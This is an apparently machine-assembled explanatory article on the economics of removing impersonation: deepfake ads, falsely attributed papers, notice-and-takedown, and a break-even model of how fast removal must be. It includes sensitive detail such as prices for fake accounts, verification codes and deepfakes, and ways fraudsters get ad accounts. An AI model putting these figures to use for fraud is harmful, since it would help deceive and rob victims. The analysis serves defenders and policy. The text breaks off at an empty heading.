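# Takedown races: what to do when making an impersonation costs less than removing it

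## What is a takedown race, and who takes part in it?

A takedown race is a repeated contest in which one side posts impersonations and the other side finds and removes them. An impersonation is content or an account that is falsely presented as coming from, showing or being endorsed by a real person or organisation. Examples include an ad in which a doctor seems to recommend a cream and a scientific paper under the name of a researcher who never saw it. Fraudsters did this long before generative AI, using copied letterheads and stolen photographs. AI has made impersonations cheap and convincing, but removing one still mostly depends on somebody noticing it, reporting it and getting a platform to act.

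### The Schuman ads

Emily Schuman writes the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere and has more than 500,000 followers on Instagram. In 2026, a selfie she had posted from her car years earlier reappeared as a sponsored ad in which she seemed to hold up a vial of GLP-1 medication (the class of drugs that includes Ozempic) for Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of. Arielle Pardes reported the case in the Guardian on 12 September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), a blog commentary, retells it from that report.

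SmarterArticles does not say who altered the selfie. Companies that sell these drugs online often use affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission on the customers they bring in. Coverage of Medvi, another GLP-1 seller, in Drug Discovery and Development includes what reads as a company promise to "work to take these ads down" when an affiliate is behind them. So the Schuman ad could have come from Gala, an agency, an affiliate or someone with no tie to the company.

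Whoever made the ad, somebody bought space for it from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Tong, Jackson, Yost and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Weight Loss Advertisements*, a letter from US state attorneys general to Meta, that the company already forbids ads for prescription drugs unless it has authorised them. So either the buyer had Meta's permission or the ad ran despite the rule. The letter lists Gala among dozens of companies that advertise GLP-1 drugs on Meta's platforms, but it does not accuse Gala of impersonating anyone.

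Schuman's followers noticed the ad before she did. A drug endorsement seemed out of character to them, and they flooded her inbox with questions. She and her manager reported the ad to Meta, and it came down after weeks of badgering. Meta presumably removed it, since only the platform or the advertiser can withdraw an ad. Another ad, in which a darker-haired Schuman applied foundation for a cosmetics brand called Meroda, was still circulating when Pardes wrote. On TikTok, generated images of her promoted a blood-testing company.

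The buyer of the ad paid Meta, and anyone who ordered the drug because Schuman's face was in the ad paid too, though SmarterArticles mentions no such customer. The followers gave their attention for nothing, and Schuman and her manager spent weeks working on the removal. SmarterArticles concludes that theburden of removal fell only on the person whose face was used. That is nearly right, though Meta also has to spend something on handling a complaint. Unlike Schuman, it had income from the ad to offset that.

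It is hard to say how much money is lost in cases like this. The US Federal Trade Commission, cited by SmarterArticles, counted $2.1 billion in reported losses in 2025 from scams that began on social media, up from $261 million in 2020, but that total includes scams that didn't use a stolen identity. A more popular claim, that deepfake scams took $3.7 billion in 2026, is a misreading. Surfshark, a VPN company, reached that figure by adding up losses from press reports between January 2020 and June 2026.

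### What counts as impersonation

"Deepfake" names a technique, though people often use the word for all of this. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as AI-made sound or pictures in which a real person appears, believably, to say or do something they never said or did. Impersonation doesn't require a deepfake, since a false author can just type someone else's name at the top of a manuscript. Impersonators also don't have to be selling anything. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) described at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that put AI voices and redrawn lips on the faces of real influencers, some of them Canadian, to push divisive videos about the US-Canada trade war. The network had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August 2026 and collected 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 per video.

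Satire also shows real people doing things they never did, but it is not impersonation so long as the audience can tell that it is a joke. That depends on where people see it. A clip reposted away from the comedy account that first posted it may fool viewers who would have laughed at the original. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026, cover much of advertising, as Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI transparency rules* (2026) explains, but for evidently satirical or artistic work they require only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

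A licensed likeness is one whose owner agreed to the use, and what matters most is which uses the agreement covers. Under the American Medical Association's 2026 policy framework, as summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a physician's consent to a digital copy should be opt-in, revocable, and specific about purpose, audience and duration. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports a lawsuit in which a creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY alleges that the company then used AI to post a video in which she appeared partly nude. If the allegation is true, the company impersonated her even though she had licensed other endorsements. An "AI-generated" label would not settle the matter, because viewers still would not know whether she had agreed to the video. According to Dazed, TikTok's rules bar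 AI-made media of public figures endorsing products, even with a label.

Some AI content copies nobody. The attorneys general complained to Meta about weight-loss ads featuring nurses, pharmacists and police officers who do not exist. Such ads can deceive buyers as badly as impersonations do, but the wrong is a false testimonial. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), an official at NAD, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, points out that a virtual persona cannot have used the product. The difference matters in a takedown race because an invented nurse has no followers who know her and no manager to press the platform, so outsiders have to notice the fake. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes how the British consumer group found seven accounts selling supposedly handmade goods, some through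 characters who were apparently AI-made. The group alerted the platforms, which removed only some of the videos.

A single campaign can use both invented people and impersonations of real ones. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, traced more than 70 invented doctors and health experts to the marketing of diet and health apps by Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company. The marketing also used the names of real physicians without their consent, and only those physicians were impersonated. One of the non-existent pharmacists in the attorneys general's letter appeared as an employee of CVS, a real pharmacy chain. If viewers would take that as the chain's endorsement, the ad impersonates CVS even though it copies no one's face.

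### How notice and takedown works

Notice and takedown is a procedure in which a platform removes content after someone reports it. In the best-known version, set out in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright holder sends the platform a notice identifying the work and the location of the copy. A platform that removes the copy promptly keeps its protection against damages. If the uploader objects with a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after about two weeks unless the copyright holder goes to court. The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar procedure to all kinds of illegal content. But copyright does not protect a person's face, and the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. Victims of impersonation therefore often rely on the platform's own rules, under which they can only request removal, and the platform both judges the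 request and carries out the decision.

Requests for removal can fail at several points. In May 2026, an AI double of Divya Perumal, a New Zealand-trained eye surgeon, appeared on Facebook promoting a supposed cure for glaucoma. She could not file a working report, according to SmarterArticles, because Meta's form required a web address and the ad, a paid promotion with no ordinary post behind it, did not have one. Joan Flaherty, a TikTok creator whose face appeared in a shop's ads, was able to file reports, but they came back as "no violation", according to Erie News Now's *A TikTok Creator Had Their Face Stolen by AI*. The podcaster Arielle Lorre wrote to both the skincare brand Skained and Meta, but the brand blocked her and Meta denied the request, Daily Dot reported.

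The actor Jamie Lee Curtis also got no reply when she complained through the proper channels about an ad with AI images of her. She then appealed publicly to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the ad was gone within two hours, according to *Jamie Lee Curtis publicly shamed Mark Zuckerberg to remove a deepfaked ad* (Morris, 2025). Deleting an ad is evidently quick, and in her case at least, the delay was in getting someone with authority to look at it.

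Some removals start without a notice. Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams* describes a system that compares faces in ads with the profile pictures of public figures, but only when Meta already suspects that the ad is a scam.

### How an ad gets from account to screen

An advertiser opens an account, adds a payment method, uploads a picture or video, and sets an audience, a budget and a bid. The platform's software, backed by some human reviewers, accepts or rejects the ad. Each time a space opens in a user's feed, the platform runs an auction among the accepted ads aimed at that user. Its software ranks them by bid, predicted chance that the user will respond, and apparent quality, and shows the winner within a fraction of a second. An ad therefore has no single moment of publication. It reaches the people most likely to respond, and the person it impersonates may never be among them.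 That may be why Schuman heard from followers about the ad impersonating her.

The account behind an ad can also be hard to find. Kaspersky's *How Meta's social networks became a platform for investment scams* points out that an advertiser can run an ad on Instagram in the name of a Facebook page without having an Instagram account. In many scams, the ad is only the first step. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) followed Canadian investment ads to websites made to look like news outlets, and from there to contact forms for would-be investors. These websites and forms are outside the ad platform, so other companies have to take them down.

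### How a paper gets from journal to index

Usually one author submits the manuscript and enters the other authors' names and contact details, and some journals never hear from the others. After acceptance, the publisher puts the paper on its website and registers a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to the paper if its web address changes. Most journal publishers do this through Crossref, a membership organisation. The publisher supplies the title, the authors' names and the web address, and Crossref records them without asking the authors whether they wrote the paper. Scholarly indexes, which are searchable databases of academic works, then pick up the paper in different ways. OpenAlex draws heavily on Crossref's records. Google Scholar's software crawls publishers' and universities' websites and doesn't need a DOI. Scopus takes papers from journals that its selection board has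 approved. Software then matches names to author profiles, so a paper falsely attributed to a real researcher can appear on that researcher's own profile.

A name that nobody checked at submission can thus remain unchecked through every later stage. It is also harder to remove than an ad, because when a publisher retracts a paper, it normally keeps the DOI and leaves the text online with a notice attached.

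### Who can stop what

| Step | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake picture, video or voice | Maker of the AI tool | Refuse to copy real people; add a watermark or provenance record that others can look for |
| Opening an ad account | Ad platform | Check the advertiser's identity; refuse the account |
| Review and auction | Ad platform | Reject the ad or keep it out of the auction |
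| Ad on screen | Ad platform or advertiser | Withdraw it; victims, followers and other users can only report it |
| Website or chat group behind the ad | Web host, domain registrar, messaging service | Close the site or group |
| Payment | Bank or card company | Block or reverse the payment |
| Submission of a paper | Journal editor | Write to every named author before accepting it |
| Publication | Publisher | Decline the paper, or retract it later |
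| DOI | Registration agency, such as Crossref | Act against a publisher that breaks its rules; it does not judge single papers |
| Indexing | Index operator | Drop the journal or paper, or detach the paper from a profile |

One company can play several of these roles. Meta, which judges complaints about stolen faces, also supplied a tool for copying them when it launched the image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Anyone with a person's Instagram username could use it to make pictures with that person's face if the account was public. The setting that allowed this was on by default, and Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

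Courts can also intervene. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the likeness of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty in deepfake videos promoting fake cures, SmarterArticles reports. An earlier order in the case had required Meta and Google to take the videos down and disclose details of the accounts behind them, a disclosure that a platform's own report form doesn't offer.

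### Keeping up, and making it pay

Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, went through something closer to a full race than the Schuman story, which centres on one removal. Wolf (2025), in *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars*, recounts that on 11 March 2025 a former colleague alerted him to an Instagram ad in which an impersonation of him invited people to join a WhatsApp investment group. The newspaper contacted Meta and the ad came down. More appeared over the following weeks, and each time Meta said it had removed what the newspaper reported. Wolf also enrolled in Meta's face-matching system, and the number of ads seemed to be falling. Then a colleague searched Meta's public ad library and found that at least three deepfake videos and a set of doctored images had run in more than 1,700 ads, which reached over 970,000 users in the EU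 alone. Ten fake accounts had bought the ads, and new accounts appeared after Meta banned some of the old ones.

This was partly a failure of speed. Whether removers can keep up depends on how many fakes appear, how soon somebody finds them and how much work each removal takes. Ad libraries and complaint records can partly answer that. A separate question is whether impersonation still pays, which depends on what a fake earns before it disappears and what its maker loses when it does. Evidence on this is scarcer because fraudsters do not publish their financial records. Wolf's impersonators kept coming back after bans, which suggests that the ads were earning money but does not prove it.

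A platform that removes every fake by evening has kept up, but the impersonator still makes a profit if an ad repays its cost in an afternoon. Slow removal, in turn, doesn't guarantee a profit. Beth Holland, who has the chronic condition lipedema, paid $300 for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor recommend it, and her card company refunded her, according to SmarterArticles. If card companies reversed most such payments and recovered the money from the sellers, an ad could stay up for weeks and earn very little. Some impersonators also want something other than money. The accounts in Steel's study were used to seek political attention, and a false paper may bring citations to whoever placed it, or give an obscure journal a respected name to show.

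## When does faster removal make impersonation unprofitable?

Faster removal makes impersonation unprofitable when a fake disappears before it has earned back what its maker loses by the removal. That loss is the restart cost, F: whatever the impersonator must spend again to return, such as a new account and new content. The hourly margin, m, is what the fake earns per hour online minus what it costs per hour to distribute. If the fake stays up for T hours, the profit from one attempt is

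mT − F

Setting this to zero gives the break-even lifetime, T* = F/m.

In an invented example, an impersonator spends $30 on an account and $1 on an AI-made video, so F is $31. The ad earns $50 an hour after the cost of ad space, so it breaks even after 0.62 hours, or 37 minutes. If the platform cuts its removal time from 24 hours to six, profit per ad falls from $1,169 to $269, and far fewer people lose money. But the impersonator still makes almost nine times the restart cost on each attempt, which is a strong incentive to try again. That incentive disappears only if the platform removes the ad in less than 37 minutes.

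Real lifetimes vary a lot. Profit in this model rises linearly with T, so an impersonator who makes many attempts earns money if the average lifetime is above T*. This can happen even if most of the fakes disappear before T*, because the profits from a few long-lived ones can cover the losses on the rest.

### Blocking fakes before anyone sees them

A platform can also reject an ad at review. If it blocks a share q of attempts, and each blocked attempt forfeits F, the average profit per attempt is (1 − q)mT − F, and the break-even lifetime becomes

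T* = F / (m(1 − q))

If the platform blocks 90% of attempts, the impersonator needs ten attempts on average to get one ad shown. That ad has to earn back $310, which takes 6.2 hours. Raising the restart cost to $500 without blocking any attempts gives the platform even longer to remove the ad before it makes a profit.

| Illustrative case | F | m | Blocked | T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, AI-made ad | $31 | $50 | 0% | 37 minutes |
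| Same ad, half the margin | $31 | $25 | 0% | 74 minutes |
| Same ad, most attempts blocked | $31 | $50 | 90% | 6.2 hours |
| Expensive account | $500 | $50 | 0% | 10 hours |
| Expensive account, most attempts blocked | $500 | $50 | 90% | 100 hours |

The blocking formula assumes that a blocked attempt forfeits all of F. If the platform rejects the ad but leaves the account open, the impersonator loses only the $1 video and can try again. Nine rejections then add $9 to the $31, and the ad breaks even after 48 minutes instead of 6.2 hours. A filter that stops 90% of fakes therefore does little to make impersonation unprofitable if failed attempts cost almost nothing.

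### Why cheaper generation leaves less time

Suppose the same video had cost $200 when an editor made it by hand. F would have been $230, and a remover would have had 4.6 hours before the ad broke even. Generative AI cuts that to 37 minutes, even if the ad is no more persuasive. If the ad is more persuasive, m rises and the time falls further. Making generation even cheaper would hardly matter, because the account already makes up nearly all of F. A free video would only reduce the break-even lifetime to 36 minutes.

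*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured a similar fall in production costs. Phishing uses messages and websites that impersonate a bank, employer or other trusted party to get people's passwords or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to its target. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write the email by hand, while their AI tool did both for about four cents. In a test on 101 volunteers, 54% clicked the link in the AI's emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, so the AI's only advantage was its lower cost. Assuming Russian wages and a middling conversion rate from clicks to money, the researchers estimated that the human expert would make $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while the AI user would make about $95 an hour more. They borrowed the conversion rates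 from legitimate marketing and left out the work of turning a click into cash, so the gap between the two earnings estimates is more believable than the dollar amounts.

The same researchers put the cost of developing their tool at $16,120. At the middling conversion rate, a phisher would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that. But the phisher keeps the tool when a defender blocks an email or closes a site, so its cost is not part of F. It affects whether somebody starts phishing, but not whether they return after a removal.

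Some parts of F are hard to express in dollars. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) scores changes to a phishing site by how long they take. Rewriting the page or its web address takes a day at most. Building up a domain's age, traffic and reputation takes weeks, which is longer than most campaigns last. These scores are assumed, not measured, but the same distinction applies to ad accounts. If a platform gives little reach to accounts without a history, an impersonator who loses an old account has to spend months aging a new one or buy one that is already aged.

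### What the remover pays

Let k be the remover's cost of finding, judging and removing one impersonation. An impersonator with a budget B can make B/F attempts, and removing them all costs kB/F, so each dollar the impersonator spends on attempts costs the remover k/F dollars.

If each fake costs $31 to make (F) and, say, $10 to remove (k), a budget of $31,000 pays for 1,000 fakes, which cost $10,000 to remove. If F falls to $5 and k stays the same, the same budget pays for 6,200 fakes, which cost $62,000 to remove. Cheap generation and cheap accounts therefore let a small group exhaust a much larger organisation, especially if a person has to review every complaint.

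But k does not appear in the formula for profit. In the $5 case, an ad earning $50 an hour breaks even after six minutes. A platform that removed every fake within five minutes would spend twice as much as the impersonator, but the impersonator would still lose money. Conversely, if k is only $1 and nobody reviews the ad for a day, the impersonation is very profitable.

A remover who cannot afford the removals builds up a backlog, so the fakes stay online longer and T eventually exceeds T*. Each attempt then brings in more than it costs, and the impersonator's budget no longer limits the number of attempts. Even when each fake loses a little money, the impersonator can make a budget last longer by reinvesting the takings. In the $31 example, removal after half an hour leaves a loss of $6 per attempt, so $31,000 lasts for more than 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000.

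Either side can also run out of resources other than money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulates a contest in which AI agents pose as victims to waste scammers' time and get information out of them. The defenders start with 1,000 email identities and the scammers with 50 mule accounts, which are bank accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. The campaign ends when either side has none left. A scammer who runs out of mule accounts may be unable to restart, even with plenty of cash.

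### How long phishing sites last

There is enough data on phishing to try the model on it. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed sites that users had reported to PhishTank, a public list, over eight weeks in early 2007. Their software visited each site twice an hour until it disappeared. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites lasted 62 hours on average after the report. Half were gone within 20 hours, but one survived for more than 17 weeks.

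Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics that were public on some of the hijacked web servers. Only twenty sites had usable daily figures. On the day a site was reported, an average of 21 people reached the page thanking them for their details, and another 15 reached it the next day. Some phishers had also left the stolen details exposed, and about half of those 414 entries were obvious nonsense, including insults to the phisher. They therefore estimated about 18 real victims for a site removed within a day, plus eight for each further day.

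Moore and Clayton valued each victim at $572, a figure from the consultancy Gartner. At that value, losses were about $430 per hour on the first day and $190 per hour afterwards. Phishers surely received less than their victims lost. But even if they kept only a tenth of the first day's losses, a site with a restart cost of $500 would have broken even in about 12 hours, and the average site lasted five times as long. Moore and Clayton did not measure restart costs, and $500 is probably high for a copied web page on a hijacked server. Consistent with the model, they concluded that removal reduced the damage even when it was slow, but was not fast enough to put phishers out of business.

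One group, known as the rock-phish gang, limited its losses from removals by keeping copies of up to 20 fake bank sites on a central server and using hijacked computers only to relay visitors there. When an internet provider disconnected one of these computers, the web address switched to another, so the removal took work but cost the gang almost nothing. Moore and Clayton found that the gang added new computers on much the same days as it lost old ones, which suggests that the replacement was automatic. The pattern was much weaker for web addresses, which the gang had to buy. Its addresses worked for 95 hours on average, and for 196 hours once it began rotating through hundreds of computers a week.

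Much of a site's lifetime passed before anyone responsible for removing it knew about it. Banks hired take-down companies, which did not share their lists with each other. According to CircleID (2008), a follow-up paper by Moore and Clayton found that sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible was unaware of them. T therefore includes the time to discovery, and a remover who deletes a site within minutes of a report may still be acting days after it went up.

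### Have lifetimes fallen since?

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on a much larger scale, checking 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour over five months. The median lifetime after detection was 5.5 hours, about a quarter of the 2007 figure, but the mean was 54 hours, only 12% lower than in 2007. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different lists of sites and different rules for deciding that a site was dead. Still, if sites earned money at a steady rate while they were up, a phisher running many of them would have lost only about an eighth of the income per site, despite the large fall in the median.

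Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with under two hours for those that barely changed. They take this as a sign that changing a site's appearance prolongs its life, but it may partly be that sites that last longer have more time to change. Each site was checked once every half hour, so it had to survive for at least 50 hours before 100 changes could be recorded.

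Phishing pages don't earn at a steady rate. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used data from a large financial company that phishers often impersonated. Many fake pages loaded images from the company's own servers, so its logs recorded when people visited them. Over a year, the study counted 4.8 million victim visits. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last, and anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first. About 62% of visits came before detection, which left at least the other 38% for a faster response to prevent.

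The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some of these attacks stayed online for months. If the hourly margins of scam ads were as unequal and averaged $50, each ad in the top tenth would earn about $445 an hour and each of the others about $6. With F at $31, the top ads would break even in four minutes and the others in about five hours. A platform could then make most fakes unprofitable by removing everything within two hours, but the business as a whole would still make money. The platform would do better to find the ads with the most reach first.

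Removal has been slower on social media than for phishing sites. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the reasons for removal that platforms must file in an EU database to estimate how long content removed as illegal in 2024 had stayed up. The average time from posting to removal was six days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 87 on Instagram. For fraud on TikTok, it was 54 days. Platforms label only a small fraction of their removals as illegal rather than as breaches of their own rules, so these cases may not be typical. The platforms report that they usually act within a day of a notice. If that is right, most of the delay comes before anyone has flagged the content, and a removal deadline that starts with the notice would not shorten that part of the delay.

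Truong and colleagues simulated how posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. Removal within nine hours on average prevented nearly all exposure. Removal within a day prevented only about 60%, because people see most posts soon after they appear. The simulation covers posts that users share with followers. Ad buyers can keep paying for new viewers as long as the ad is up, so a steady hourly margin is more realistic for ads than for ordinary posts.

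### When the margin is negative

If distribution costs more than a campaign brings in, m is negative and the campaign loses more the longer it runs, so it has no break-even lifetime. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) found something close to this in spam for an online pharmacy. The spam did not necessarily impersonate anyone, but it is one of the few cases in which outsiders have measured both the audience and the sales.

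The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, by inserting their own machines into its chain of command. They changed the links in some of the emails so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the pharmacy. When a visitor tried to check out, the copy showed an error page, and the researchers counted a sale. Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send almost 348 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. Their orders came to $2,731.88.

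At the price the researchers quote, sending that much spam through a commercial spammer would have cost more than $25,000, which would have meant a loss of roughly $50 an hour on the days the campaign was active. Storm kept sending anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspected that the people selling the drugs also ran the network and so paid little for each additional email. They estimated that all of Storm could take in about $7,000 a day from the pharmacy spam, of which the sellers would keep perhaps half. The researchers warned against applying their conversion rate elsewhere, and 28 sales from one campaign is a small sample.

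Still, the example shows that the same fake can lose money for one person and make money for another, depending on who pays for distribution. Someone who buys ads with a stolen card is in the same position as Storm's owners. The example also shows why blocking can achieve so little when attempts are cheap. Mail servers turned away about three quarters of the emails, which roughly quadrupled the cost of each one delivered, but sending cost so little to begin with, under $80 per million emails, that delivery was still very cheap.

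*Spamalytics* barely covers restart costs. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) found that in three of four ways of making money from hijacked computers, the set-up cost was at most 1.1% of one month's revenue. Running costs were also very low. If the owner had to pay the full set-up cost again after every shutdown, about eight hours of operation would cover it.

### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that income stops when the fake is removed, but in investment scams it often continues. Anyone who joined a WhatsApp group through one of the Martin Wolf ads could keep losing money after Meta removed the ad. The model can still work if m counts the money that each hour's recruits will eventually pay, but an outsider can hardly estimate that while the ad is running. Income from simple sales can also arrive late. In the Storm experiment, about 10% of the clicks came between a week and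 a month after the email, so closing the pharmacy's website a week after the email could still prevent some sales.

Other frauds pay all at once. A phone call in a cloned voice that persuades an employee to wire money is over before anyone could take it down, so T doesn't apply. Profit depends only on the chance of success, the size of the payment and the cost of trying. Banks may still be able to stop the transfer.

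When ads share an account, F depends on whether the platform deletes a single ad or bans the account. The accounts behind the Wolf ads bought an average of about 170 ads each. At the invented prices above, deleting one ad costs the impersonator $1, which the next ad earns back in just over a minute. Banning the account costs the impersonator another $30, but that is only about 18 cents for each of the 170 ads. The ban has a larger effect by stopping all the account's ads at once, including those nobody has reported. That effect may not last long if the impersonator has spare accounts ready, as the rock-phish gang had spare computers.

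Finally, some impersonators aren't after money. A student who posts a fake nude of a classmate has no hourly margin, and may have got what they wanted once the class has seen it. Truong and colleagues estimated that TikTok took an average of six days to remove intimate images posted without consent, which is much faster than for fraud but probably still far too slow for the victim. Taking away income would achieve nothing against such a student, or against political impersonators and false authors, since they may have none. Each new attempt still takes money or effort (F), so raising F can limit how many fakes they produce.

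## What do impersonating and removing cost in practice?

The examples so far used made-up prices, such as $30 for an account and $1 for a video, but real prices are about that size. Impersonators buy most of what they need on markets whose prices outsiders can look up. Removal is harder to price because victims do much of the work unpaid and platforms do the rest out of public view.

### Voices, faces and text

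Fortune reported in 2025 that a few seconds of recorded speech are now enough to make a convincing voice clone, including breathing noises. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that the security company Group-IB had found off-the-shelf cloning services for less than $10 a month. A subscriber can presumably make many clones, so each additional one costs very little.

Criminal sellers ask for more, with darknet ads for real-time deepfakes starting at $50 for a video and $30 for a voice message (Kaspersky, 2025). The minimum price fell about sixfold from an older range of $300 to $20,000 per minute. Kaspersky announced that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper, but it compared the new $50 minimum with the top of the older range. Even a sixfold drop may be an overestimate, since a seller on a hacking forum was already offering deepfake video for $20 a minute in 2020, according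 to Biometric Update. These are all asking prices, and a darknet buyer may get a poor fake or nothing.

On Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models and pictures, users can post "bounties", which are public requests with a reward attached. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. The average reward was $6.00 for adult content and $5.30 for everything else. Both figures are lower bounds, because some requesters paid extra outside the system. Of these bounties, 323 were for deepfakes of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. The paper gives no separate average for deepfakes, which may have cost more or less than the rest. Civitai banned requests for content depicting real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them.

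About three fifths of all the bounties were for a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a new face, object or style. Anyone who has the add-on for an actress's face can keep making pictures of her after a takedown without buying it again, so its price is not part of F. Many impersonators don't need to pay for one at all. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai, free to download.

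Studying one target and writing one email cost four cents with the spear-phishing researchers' tool, which is a rough guide to the cost of generating a scientific paper. A paper is much longer and needs references and figures, but even at 50 times the price it would cost only $2. This guess leaves out any fee the journal charges.

### Accounts

Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

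Over the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. The worldwide average also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for Instagram and X, and $0.11 for TikTok to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. On the two messaging apps, other users can see the phone number, so an impersonator needs one from the right country. But a Facebook account opened with a Russian number can target people in Japan, so Japan's high prices do little to protect them.

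These prices don't account for codes that fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer needs about five codes per account. If the vendor charges for failures, that costs about $1.24 at the average US price, which is still cheap. A code only gets the buyer through registration. WhatsApp told reporters that it screens users on technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers, according to The Jerusalem Post. In the same article, Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper for Science, called the method sound.

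Some sellers offer ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, compared their prices. In late 2025 an ordinary fake account cost about one euro cent on Instagram and nine on Facebook. Accounts ready to place ads cost more, apparently up to about €15. The researchers bought some and ran test ads on five platforms, and €130 bought 206,234 views. Their ads were non-political and not scams, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the platforms would have stopped a fraudulent one.

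The same team bought fake likes, comments and followers, then tracked the roughly 30,000 accounts that supplied them. Five weeks later, X had removed 82% of the accounts on its platform, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. The average across platforms was about half, up from 13% in 2024. An impersonator whose account survives can reuse it, and F is then only the price of new content.

### The Reuters test

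In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested how easily he could place get-rich-quick ads on Facebook and Instagram. His December 2025 account appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the pair's prize-winning articles. The ads asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Horwitz told the intermediaries who supplied his ad accounts that he intended to break Meta's rules, and none refused him. Each account cost $30 or less, plus a commission on his ad spending.

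The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people got in touch, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told them all that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

He impersonated nobody and took no money, so his test measured costs but not income. He had planned to spend about $300 on ads. If he spent it all, each enquiry cost about $8, and the whole campaign, including one account, cost about $330. Victims of investment scams reported losing more than $10,000 each on average in 2025, according to testimony by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One such loss would cover 30 campaigns of this size, so a fraudster could break even on ads and accounts with one victim per thousand enquiries.

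That estimate is too favourable to the fraudster, who also has to persuade victims and move the money where their banks can't recover it. People who lose small amounts are also less likely to report it, which raises the average reported loss. But even if the true costs were ten times higher, one victim per hundred enquiries would cover them.

### Which costs AI has lowered

In Horwitz's budget, ad space cost about ten times as much as an account, and he mentions no cost for the pictures. Meta's own software offered him ten AI-made variants of his ad, some with people of different ethnicities and one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them. A fraudster who accepted would get several versions of an ad without hiring a designer or opening another program.

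Generative AI has not made ad space or accounts cheaper. Advertisers still have to win ad space at auction. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the prices of fake accounts rose on every platform between 2024 and 2025, which they take partly as a sign that platforms have become better at blocking such accounts. An impersonator who loses an account with every removal therefore saves little if video becomes even cheaper.

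AI may also be lowering the cost of accounts less directly, by helping people pass identity checks. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' collection, Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertisers, found that some used AI to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. Group-IB gathered more than 300 posts from sellers and developers between 2022 and September 2025 with keywords such as "deepfake" and "KYC" ("know your customer", banks' identity checks). Moving stolen money requires bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, and a fake face might help to open one. It is unclear how much cheaper AI has made these accounts.

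The larger saving may be in labour. Investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If software can replace the people who type the messages, the fraudster keeps more of each victim's money. In the model, that raises m but does not change F.

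### How much fraud involves AI

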